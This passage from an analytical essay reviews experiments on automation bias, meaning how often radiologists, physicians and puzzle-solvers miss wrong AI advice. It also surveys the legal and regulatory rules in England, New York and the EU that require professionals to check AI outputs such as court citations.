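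This comparison is stronger evidence of harm because the same readers saw the same cases with and without the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that with the AI, they looked at these cancers less often and for less time. Some misses therefore probably happened before the reader had judged the lesion at all. Omissions are already hard to find, and this result suggests that a reviewer who would have found one on her own may stop looking once an AI has checked the material.

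The experiment was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors. Its result is also compatible with AI helping overall, because readers who are bad at finding what the AI missed can still find more cancers in total if the AI misses few. Sánchez's review covers the MASAI trial, which randomised more than 105,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme. AI-supported reading had a sensitivity of 80.5%, against 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists.

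### Doctors who consult a chatbot

Unlike mammography software, which gives a category or marks a spot, a chatbot gives an argument, which a reader might find either easier to fault or more persuasive. Qazi and colleagues tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

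Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%.

These averages don't show the catch rate, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If that group did as well as the first on its three sound cases, it must have been right on about 62% of the other three to average 76.1%. Some of these physicians never saw the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. If those who didn't consult it were right 90.5% of the time, those who did were right on roughly half of the cases with bad advice. This estimate is rough and the trial was small, but it suggests that these physicians did better than most of the radiologists.

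The training course did not remove the effect, so this result offers little reassurance to employers who rely on one. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped, if at all.

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as an AI might have made that mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compares consultations in which doctors could see an AI assistant's suggestions with consultations in which the suggestions were generated but hidden. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations if they could see it and in 38.8% if they couldn't.

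On those figures, more than two-thirds of the cases in which doctors appeared to follow the assistant's advice would have turned out the same without it. The remaining 17 points may be a real effect of the advice, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = .09). The study deliberately used difficult cases, and one of its three authors was from the company that makes the assistant. Overall, the doctors did better with the assistant. Their list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it.

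The 38.8% is a different problem for anyone who runs a check, because the doctors often made the AI's mistake by themselves. A reviewer who makes the same mistake as the AI will approve it even if she forms her own answer before seeing the AI's. In the earlier example, the auditor and the AI system that disagreed over 230 leases made independent errors, so each could in principle catch the other's.

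Kücking and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 223 health professionals. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that correct AI advice raised the probability of an accurate decision "by a factor of ten", and that wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the level without AI. A tenfold rise in probability is possible only if fewer than one decision in ten was right to begin with. The figure more likely refers to odds, the ratio of right decisions to wrong ones, in which case 50% accuracy would rise to about 91%. The finding about wrong advice matters more here because it compares people with their unaided baseline, which the mammography experiment did not do.

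Other studies found smaller gaps in the same direction. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosing autism in children were right 62.5% of the time with correct advice and 40.0% with wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-ray examinations gave an answer before and after AI feedback. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by only 4.8 points, although students lost 9.6. Committing to an answer before seeing the feedback may have protected them.

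The most encouraging figure comes from an older technology, the computer-read electrocardiogram. *Black Box Warning*, an article on chatbots in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms on which the machine had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, which implies a catch rate of about 75%, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. One plausible reason for the catch rate is that a trained reader can compare the printed diagnosis with the trace. Liu and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that people defer more as an automated answer becomes harder to verify. If that holds outside medicine, a catch rate measured on citations, which take a minute to look up, will overstate how often professionals catch errors in a valuation model.

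### Cognitive surrender

Law firm leaders worry about "cognitive surrender", a term Shaw and Nave (2026) use more exactly in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. In their experiments, it means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that the output overrides both intuition and deliberation.

The three experiments involved 1,372 people and used questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the tempting first answer is wrong. In the most famous question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could open a chatbot next to each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others.

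The table gives the share of questions that people got right in the first and third experiments.

| Condition | No AI | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, people opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they opened it and it was wrong, they rejected its answer only 20.2% of the time. This figure overstates how often people deferred to the chatbot, because its wrong answer was the one the puzzle itself suggests, and some people would have given that answer anyway. Comparing them with people who had no chatbot avoids this problem. By that measure, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, or nearly a third of the right answers people would otherwise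 have given.

Based on the first row of the table, access to the AI raises overall accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 36% of the time, so even a poor chatbot would have helped on average. People can surrender their judgement and still score better, which is probably one reason they do it.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked about confidence after each question. A rating ten points higher went with 22% better odds of being correct, but confidence did not differ significantly between questions the AI got right and those it got wrong. A supervisor therefore can't find the bad outputs by asking reviewers which ones they felt unsure about. The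 clinicians diagnosing autism showed a similar pattern.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. They got fewer questions right, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit made them worse at telling good advice from bad. Among people who used the chatbot more than once, accuracy on the questions with wrong advice was 12.1% with the time limit and 20.4% without it, so even people with unlimited time got most of these questions wrong.

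Pay and feedback worked better. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the correct advice, so they had become better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

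More effort raised accuracy in every condition, but wrong advice still misled people. As the table shows, pay and feedback also made people much better at the questions without AI. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 19 points from that higher baseline, compared with 12 points in the control group. The difference between those two losses is uncertain because the baselines come from a single question per person.

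Shaw and Nave tested pay and feedback only together, so their experiment can't show which of them mattered. A firm can reward careful review, but it can rarely tell a reviewer straight away whether she was right, because it doesn't already have the correct answer.

These participants came from a university laboratory and an online panel, and they solved puzzles for little or no money. None were professionals doing their own work. An auditor knows her subject, keeps working papers and can lose her licence, all of which should help her catch errors. But anyone can check an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle in ten seconds, and few professional conclusions are that easy to verify. The experiments show that people adopt wrong answers they could have checked, but they didn't measure how often auditors do so.

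### Why a better tool can have a worse reviewer

In most of the experiments above, the AI was wrong more often than the tools that firms keep using. It was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms, half of the flawed group's cases in Pakistan and about half of Shaw and Nave's questions. A firm would soon stop using a tool that was wrong this often. There is good reason to expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

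People are more likely to miss things that appear rarely, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one display in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

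The effect also appears when experts do their usual work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 cancers and 50 normal cases into a hospital's ordinary breast-screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

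One reason professionals miss AI errors is that a reviewer who hasn't found one must decide when to stop looking. After each error-free output, she learns that the last few minutes of searching were wasted, so over time she stops sooner. When an output does contain an error, she may stop before reaching it.

A reviewer needs more evidence to call something an error when errors are rare. Suppose an odd phrase appears in 80% of an AI system's wrong memos and 10% of its correct ones. If half of all memos are wrong, a memo with the odd phrase is wrong 89% of the time. If only 1% are wrong, a memo with the same phrase is wrong about 7% of the time. After a dozen false alarms, the reviewer will probably start to let odd phrases pass. This is a reasonable response to weaker evidence, but it means she will miss the occasional memo that is wrong.

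Reviewers can therefore catch a smaller share of errors when a tool is more accurate, even if they are just as skilled and careful. That doesn't necessarily make the tool more dangerous. The next table applies the miss rates from the 2005 experiment to 1,000 AI outputs, assuming that reviewing documents is similar to searching pictures.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors per 1,000 | Caught | Escaped | Catch rate |
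|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 465 | 35 | 93% |
| 10% | 100 | 84 | 16 | 84% |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 3 | 70% |

The catch rate falls at each step, and so does the number of escaped errors. Escaped errors increase only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. For example, if a tool's error rate fell from 2% to 1% while the reviewer's miss rate rose from 20% to 45%, escaped errors would rise from 4 to 4.5 per 1,000. That is possible, but the visual-search results are far from showing such an increase. A more realistic danger is that a firm switches to the better tool, keeps its old estimate of how much its reviewers catch, and promises clients more protection than the review provides.

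The AI experiments described above did not vary how often the AI was wrong, so they can't confirm that the effect carries over to AI advice. Documents also differ from images because a reader can check a memo citation by citation, and a fixed procedure leaves less room to stop early than a visual search does. Still, the radiologists' results give little reason to assume that professional training removes the effect. If the effect does carry over, it makes the laboratory catch rates too high as estimates of practice, and the 46% that very experienced radiologists managed would be lower with a tool that was wrong once in a hundred images.

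### Evidence that points the other way

Some evidence suggests that professionals keep their own judgement. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. Patients in two of the three groups talked to a chatbot called PreA before their appointment. PreA then wrote a report for the specialist, with a medical history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests.

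Tao and colleagues tested whether a statistical classifier could distinguish the notes of specialists who had received a report from those of specialists who hadn't. It did hardly better than chance, and separate comparisons of history-taking, examination, diagnosis, test ordering and treatment found no significant differences. They call this "compelling evidence" against direct adoption of AI content in real clinical work. The finding deserves weight because these were real consultations of about three minutes, in which busy doctors had a strong incentive to copy.

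However, the researchers deliberately made copying difficult by having the specialists read the report on the patient's phone, so that they couldn't paste it into their notes. The trial also contained no planted errors, so it can't show how often specialists catch errors. When researchers compared PreA's reports with the specialists' notes, the diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases. Outright disagreement was under 6% for every part of the report they compared, and in the remaining cases the specialist had left no note to compare. If the doctor and chatbot would usually have reached the same diagnosis anyway, the notes usually can't show whether the doctor worked it out or adopted the chatbot's.

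The specialists did use the reports. Of the 72 who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among the most valuable features. They spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. The trial gives good evidence that doctors don't inevitably copy what an AI writes, but little evidence about whether they would notice a mistake.

Professionals also reject correct AI advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners assessed Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. Correct suggestions led them to correct a wrong first decision in only about 8% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision even though the AI agreed with it, which simple distrust of the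 AI doesn't easily explain. Non-experts were more likely to benefit from correct advice.

Doctors may ignore chatbots in a similar way. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone did far better than either group. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model the wrong questions, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

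Auditors have also shown reluctance to rely on AI. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's complex accounting estimate, telling some that it came from their firm's AI system and others that it came from a human specialist. Those told it came from the AI proposed smaller corrections to the estimate, particularly when the client had based it on relatively objective inputs.

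In that experiment, discounting the AI meant going easier on the client. An auditor who always picked the less troublesome answer would accept an AI's result without checking if it showed no problem, and discount it if it did. She would look too trusting in one experiment and too sceptical in another. The experiments don't show that real auditors behave like this, but some might, so a high number of overrides in a firm's records would not prove that reviewers catch errors, because they could be overriding the AI when it is right.

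There is less experimental evidence on legal work. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned law students to complete realistic legal tasks with a general AI reasoning model, with a legal research tool that retrieves real sources, or without AI. The reasoning model deepened the students' analysis but introduced some hallucinations into their finished work. Students with the legal research tool produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI. The researchers planted no errors, so the results include only the fabrications students missed, not the ones they caught.

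## What the rules require a professional to check

A professional who signs an AI system's incorrect conclusion has not necessarily broken a rule. Some rules make her responsible for the finished work but let her choose the method, while others require specific steps, such as opening every case she cites. The distinction matters because even careful reviewers miss errors, and careless ones often sign work that happens to be correct.

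### Four kinds of duty

Some rules make a professional responsible for her work however she produced it. Others require a specific check, such as comparing each quotation with its source, and she breaks them by skipping it. A third kind requires certification, a signed statement that someone carried out a required check. Finally, the law reserves some decisions to a human, who may take advice from software but must make the decision herself.

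Suppose one reviewer signs a correct AI output without reading it, while another spends a day checking an output and misses a false figure. Which of them is in breach depends on what the duty requires.

| Duty | Unread output that is right | Checked output that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for the result | No breach | She must answer for the error |
| Carry out a stated check | Breach | No breach |
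| Certify the check | Breach, because the statement is false | No breach, unless she also certified that there were no errors |
| Reserve the decision to a human | Breach, if the AI in effect decided | No breach |

A duty to answer for the result doesn't require anyone to know in advance which check works. But it usually takes effect only once someone finds an error, and many errors in private files are probably never found. A regulator can enforce a stated check at any time by asking for the record, although professionals may then do only what the rule names. Certification makes a skipped check a false statement, which is easier to prove than carelessness, but it doesn't find errors by itself. A duty to reserve a decision for a person is the hardest to enforce, since outsiders can't easily tell whether that person decided or merely agreed.

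### *Ayinde* and the duty to open the source

The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), in which two judges heard two unrelated cases together.

In *Ayinde*, a barrister challenged a London council over her client's housing. Prince notes in *AI and the evolving risks to justice* that the submissions contained fabricated citations and misrepresented a statutory provision. Five of the cited cases were invented. The barrister denied using generative AI, but the judges concluded that she had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and lied about it. Either would be contempt of court, though they decided not to start contempt proceedings.

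In *Al-Haroun*, the claimant sought about £89 million from two banks. Of the 45 citations his side put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist. He had done the legal research himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. A client normally has good reasons to believe that his lawyer has good reasons for what he says. Here the lawyer was relying on the client, so their trust in each other did not rest on anyone having checked the law reports.

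The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their professional work. Their examples were the government's legislation website, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable publishers. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research, as the supervisors in *Cork v Smith* did less than a year later. The judges also wanted managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures, because they thought guidance alone had not been enough.

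Comparing a brief with the sources it cites works well as a stated check because it reliably exposes invented cases and a supervisor can easily repeat it. It works poorly for other professional conclusions. No website lists the correct discount rate for a lease, and the comparison won't reveal sources the brief left out.

### What English solicitors answer for

In its warning notice *Misuse of AI* (17 August 2026), the Solicitors Regulation Authority explains that it sets standards without prescribing exactly how solicitors should meet them, so solicitors mostly answer for results. Because AI has no legal personality, they remain accountable for their work however they prepared it, and the regulator doesn't consider reliance on AI output a suitable defence for false citations. It also reminds them that, according to *Ayinde*, a court will probably be right to refer a lawyer to her regulator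 for filing false citations.

One part of the notice comes close to specifying a check. It says a solicitor should be sure that every case she cites is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances her argument. A database search can show whether a case exists, but someone has to read the case to know whether it supports the argument. About a quarter of the AI errors in court filings that LawDistrict classified were misrepresentations of real cases, which a search for the case name would not expose.

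The regulator's rules on omissions are weaker. Its code of conduct requires solicitors to draw the court's attention to relevant cases and statutes "of which you are aware". A solicitor who read only an AI summary isn't aware of a precedent the AI missed. She might still have breached her general duty to provide a competent service, but proving that would require showing that a competent solicitor would have found the precedent.

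Supervisors may breach the rules if false citations reach a court without adequate review. Firms must have effective systems for supervising work and managing risk. New Law Journal reports that the SRA extended its supervision guidance to AI in June. Solicitors must also be able to justify their decisions to the regulator, so they have reason to record what they checked.

The SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette. Some came from senior judges, and several came from solicitors reporting themselves. The figure is a poor measure of how often solicitors fail to check AI outputs, because a report is an allegation and the investigations also cover breaches of confidentiality, such as pasting a client's papers into a public chatbot.

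### Checking in proportion

American lawyers have more explicit permission to check less. In July 2024 the American Bar Association, the national professional body, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The opinion advises on the association's model rules, but each state's own rules bind its lawyers. Williams reports that, under the opinion, the right amount of verification depends on the tool and "the specific task that it performs". A lawyer may verify less if prior testing of the tool gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

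The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If she has tested the tool by reading a subset of the contracts herself and found its summaries accurate, she doesn't necessarily have to read the rest.

This is sensible in principle, because the tool would save no time if every lawyer had to redo everything. But the example doesn't specify how many contracts are enough. Suppose she reads 20 leases out of 2,000 and finds 20 accurate summaries. A tool that got 14% of summaries wrong would still pass that test about one time in twenty (0.86^20 ≈ 0.049), so she can't confidently rule out about 280 bad summaries in the full set.

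Test results may also not apply to the next job. Williams gives the example of a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and then asks it to draft arguments from a large set of long ones. The tasks differ in ways she may not notice, and the model may have changed while keeping the same name.

A lawyer who can't easily check an output still has choices under these duties. Williams lists declining the task, doing it without the tool, using the tool only on the parts the lawyer can verify, and redoing the work in full. The lawyer can also check what she can, accept the remaining risk and sign. This is probably the most common choice, and it may still expose her to liability.

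### What a New York signature certifies

New York's courts adopted a certification rule but made it optional for each court. The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) created Part 161 of the court rules, in force since 1 June. Under its statewide policy, lawyers and parties may use AI to prepare court papers and shouldn't have to disclose it, because their duties are the same with or without AI. The policy covers civil and criminal cases but not materials offered as evidence.

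An appendix contains a model rule that individual courts may adopt. In courts that have adopted it, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must carefully review it and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Their signature certifies both that they conducted the review and that the paper contains no such content. A lawyer who spent all day reviewing but missed one fake case would therefore have certified something untrue.

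Mondaq's *New York's Part 161* explains that the certification is implicit in the signature, so there is no separate form, and that it applies court by court. The New York Unified Court System's notice to lawyers, *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026), is less clear about the court-by-court application. It presents careful review as a requirement of Part 161, but in the order those words appear only in the optional model rule.

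Under the model rule, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies less than a client might suppose. She doesn't certify that the tool suited the task, that the real cases she cites support her argument, or that no important case is missing. Older rules fill part of the gap, since she already certifies, by signing any paper in these courts, that it contains no false material statement of fact and no frivolous legal argument. Williams concludes that a lawyer who certifies a filing takes personal responsibility for it but doesn't assert that her reliance on the AI was appropriate. The certificate records that a review happened, but the review's effectiveness depends on failure rates that nobody has measured.

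Federal courts in the same city have tried other approaches. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) describes a bankruptcy court rule that requires litigants to "review and verify any computer-generated content" but not to disclose it. Judge Broderick of the federal district court wants an express certification and provides a sample. Ropes & Gray's *New York* adds that his order could be read to cover AI use at any stage of preparation except research, so lawyers may be unsure when they need to certify.

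An express certificate at least makes the signer notice what she is promising. When the certificate is implicit, a person without a lawyer may unknowingly certify that a review took place. New York's model rule applies to people without lawyers as well as to lawyers.

### Witnesses and experts in England

An express assurance of verification can also be unreliable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026) describes *Cornwall Council v M and F*, a family case in which a social worker wrote expert reports about three children. She said that Microsoft Copilot had helped her organise and draft the original report but had done no analysis, and that she had reviewed, amended and verified all the content. Two of her later reports still contained Copilot's comments on its own drafting, including a remark that one version was more likely to withstand cross-examination.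 In oral evidence she said that Copilot had generated the whole of one report from her notes, though she maintained that the opinions were hers. The judge was also concerned about a lack of rigour in her evidence and gave it no significant weight.

The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body for the civil courts of England and Wales, held a consultation mainly on whether to require declarations. It began in February 2026 and ended with a final report on 29 October. According to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026), the report makes 15 recommendations, none of them in force, and some rule changes could come in April.

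The council recommends no declaration for lawyers' written arguments, and respondents broadly agreed that existing professional duties were enough. However, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026), the council wants the rules to make clear that a specific legal professional must take responsibility for each document. That named person would answer for the result, and nobody could later claim that a colleague was responsible for checking it.

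Ordinary witnesses would face a much stricter rule. To keep the evidence in their own words, they would have to declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements, as Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports. In effect, the council is reserving the task for a human and requiring a certificate that the human did it, and a lawyer's careful review would not be a substitute.

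The contentious word is "influenced". The Civil Justice Council's consultation paper, *Interim Report and Consultation Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), had exempted uses such as transcription and spell-checking. Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) quotes the new definition, which covers a tool that affects the "selection, analysis, development or evaluation" of content without producing any. The firm fears this could cover harmless uses, such as putting raw evidence into chronological order, and the council recommends that the rules identify which activities count.

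The wording is broad for a good reason, though. The Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* gives the hypothetical example of an employee who asks an AI assistant to turn notes about a failed software project into a polished account. The assistant might choose which events to emphasise or make a causal link sound firmer. The employee may find no obvious errors when she checks the text, even though the AI has influenced her evidence.

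Experts would have to make a declaration only if AI generated or influenced the substance of their reports. They would then have to describe their method in enough detail for opponents and the court to test it, naming the tool where necessary. This may catch more errors than a promise of careful review, because it lets others check the work and opponents have a strong incentive to check it well.

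The council's original remit excluded people without lawyers, who account for most of the hallucination cases in both the American and British counts. The council now recommends urgent work on guidance for them.

### Banks, clinics, insurers and engineers

Outside litigation, some rules apply to the tool before anyone reads an output. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, guidance to banks on the risks of relying on models. Banks were to examine whether a model's design was sound, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it. They also needed "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who were objective about the model and had enough influence to get it changed.

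This approach requires the institution to find out the error rate. It suits a credit model that scores thousands of loans, because defaults eventually show how good the scores were. Legal memos and strategic judgements can seldom be checked so clearly.

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on those recommendations. This condition applies to the product, so a clinician who never reviews the basis doesn't violate it. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the exemption, even if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

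California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since January 2025, instead reserves a decision for health professionals. A health insurer's AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent health professional must make that determination after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. Because the Act lists what they must consider, an insurer can't comply by having a doctor simply approve a queue of AI refusals, but an inspector would still need some record of what the doctor opened to establish a breach.

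Engineers have an older version of the same idea. American licensing rules generally let an engineer seal only work done under her "responsible charge", which the model law for the states defines as direct control and personal supervision. An engineer who reviews a finished design from an AI system may not meet that standard, even if her review is excellent, because she didn't direct the work. The boundary is debatable, since engineers have long sealed designs that depend on structural analysis software they didn't write, although they chose the method and the inputs.

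UK auditors are mainly responsible for the result. The auditing standard on quality management, ISA (UK) 220, gives the partner in charge overall responsibility for the quality of the audit, and its guidance lists automation bias as a possible obstacle to professional scepticism. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, published guidance in 2025 that is largely about how firms should document AI tools. In a review the same year, it found that the largest firms generally weren't monitoring how automated tools affected audit quality.

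### European law on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies across professions to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias.

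Awareness is a modest requirement, and flawed advice still misled some of the physicians in Pakistan even though all of them had trained in evaluating AI output critically. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 goes further and, with some exceptions, requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

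The high-risk duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. European regulators' guidelines say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, so a lender can't avoid the restriction by having an employee click "approve" on each result. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement" for the same purpose.

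The EU's Court of Justice went further in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, holding that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The score may therefore still count as an automated decision when a person makes the final choice, if she nearly always follows it.

A reviewer who usually agrees with an AI system may be checking its outputs carefully or approving them without checking. If the system is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 95% of the time. To tell the two kinds of reviewer apart, an inspector would have to examine what the reviewer did when the system was wrong.

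### Procedure in place of evidence

Williams, who works at a New York appeal court, argues that rules like these substitute procedure for evidence. He analysed the documents that govern AI use in New York's justice system, from court rules to training materials. In his view, a lawyer can't decide how much to rely on a tool without knowing how often and how badly it fails at the task, and how likely someone is to catch the failure.

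The New York documents repeatedly call for such evidence without supplying it. One advises legal aid organisations to track their own error rates. The state bar association's committee on AI acknowledges in its ethics guidelines that independent benchmarks aren't available, yet tells lawyers to vet tools for reliability. Institutions rely instead on policies, training, pilot tests and human review, which are easy to audit and create an illusion of diligence. The law firm's policy in *Withers* required verification but didn't specify how much.

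Williams contrasts this with electronic discovery, where software searches a fixed collection for documents relevant to a lawsuit. People can label a sample, calculate what share of the relevant documents the software found, and report the figure to the court. American courts have accepted such software on this basis for over a decade.

The evidence on generative AI is thin by comparison. Williams cites one study in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, and another in which general-purpose models answered 58% to 82% of questions about case law incorrectly. Both studies tested software from 2024 or earlier, so a lawyer can't apply either figure to the tools she uses now.

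One reply is that some checks are needed whatever the tool's error rate. A lawyer should open every case she cites whether her tool invents one citation in ten or one in ten thousand, because the check takes minutes and a fake case can end her client's claim. Williams accepts that citation checking is a defined task with adequate tools, although automated checkers aren't a complete answer. In a benchmark he cites, the checker that found the most errors caught 83% of them but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. His criticism is therefore a weak objection to the duty in *Ayinde* but a much stronger one to Opinion 512, because nobody can check in proportion to a risk of unknown size.

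Williams also goes too far in arguing that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents because each one is unique, since each lease is unique too. A firm could take 200 AI memos on one kind of question, have people redo the research without seeing the memos, and count the errors. This would be expensive, and experts would disagree about some of the answers, but Williams proposes much the same thing in his own research agenda. A regulator could require vendors or large firms to run such tests, as banking supervisors did with models, and let small practices use the results. This would meet his objection that the burden now falls on those least able to carry it.

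### Whether oversight excuses bad tools

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies, and compared them with research on how people behave. He concludes that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. They defer to an algorithm's bad advice, override its good advice, and often can't judge how accurate it is.

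In his view, the failure leaves errors uncaught and also legitimises flawed tools. A government that promises human oversight can more easily adopt an algorithm it couldn't otherwise defend, because it can tell critics that a person will always make the final decision. If that person can't do the job, the policy has made the algorithm easier to adopt without making it safe.

The experiments in the last section only partly support the first step of his argument. Inexperienced radiologists did very badly when the advice was wrong, but clinicians rejected most of the wrong heart-trace readings. People can oversee some systems fairly well, so the claim that they generally can't is too strong, and even an imperfect check removes some errors.

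Whether the check makes people safer overall depends on what would have happened without the rule. Suppose a benefits office decides 1,000 claims. Its officials working alone would get 60 wrong. An algorithm would get 100 wrong, and officials reviewing its decisions would catch 30 of those, leaving 70. If the office would have used the algorithm anyway, the oversight rule prevents 30 errors. If the office adopted the algorithm only because the rule made it acceptable, the rule has added 10 errors.

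Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that people can carry out the proposed oversight. The public could then review and reject the agency's case. One objection is that this would delay useful tools, including some that outperform the officials they would assist. The proposal also suits public agencies better than a solicitor using a chatbot to draft a letter. But a regulator or a large firm could adopt the central requirement without public approval, by refusing to count human review as a safeguard until someone has measured what the reviewers catch.

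He also objects that when an algorithm fails, oversight rules shift blame to the official who approved its output and away from the vendor who built it and the managers who bought it.

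## Who answers when an unchecked output does harm

Green's complaint about misplaced blame applies well beyond government. The person who signs an AI output may lack the knowledge to recognise an error, the time to look for it, or the authority to stop using the tool. The vendor designed and tested the system, and the firm's managers bought it, set the deadlines and decided how long a review should take. Although they didn't sign the output, they may have had more power to prevent the error than the person who did.

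Answering for harm can mean paying compensation, facing professional discipline, or both, and these consequences can fall on different people. For example, a firm may pay compensation for a mistake while only the signer loses her licence.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. A system that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict, so he concluded that it would be unfair to blame anyone for some of the harm it does.

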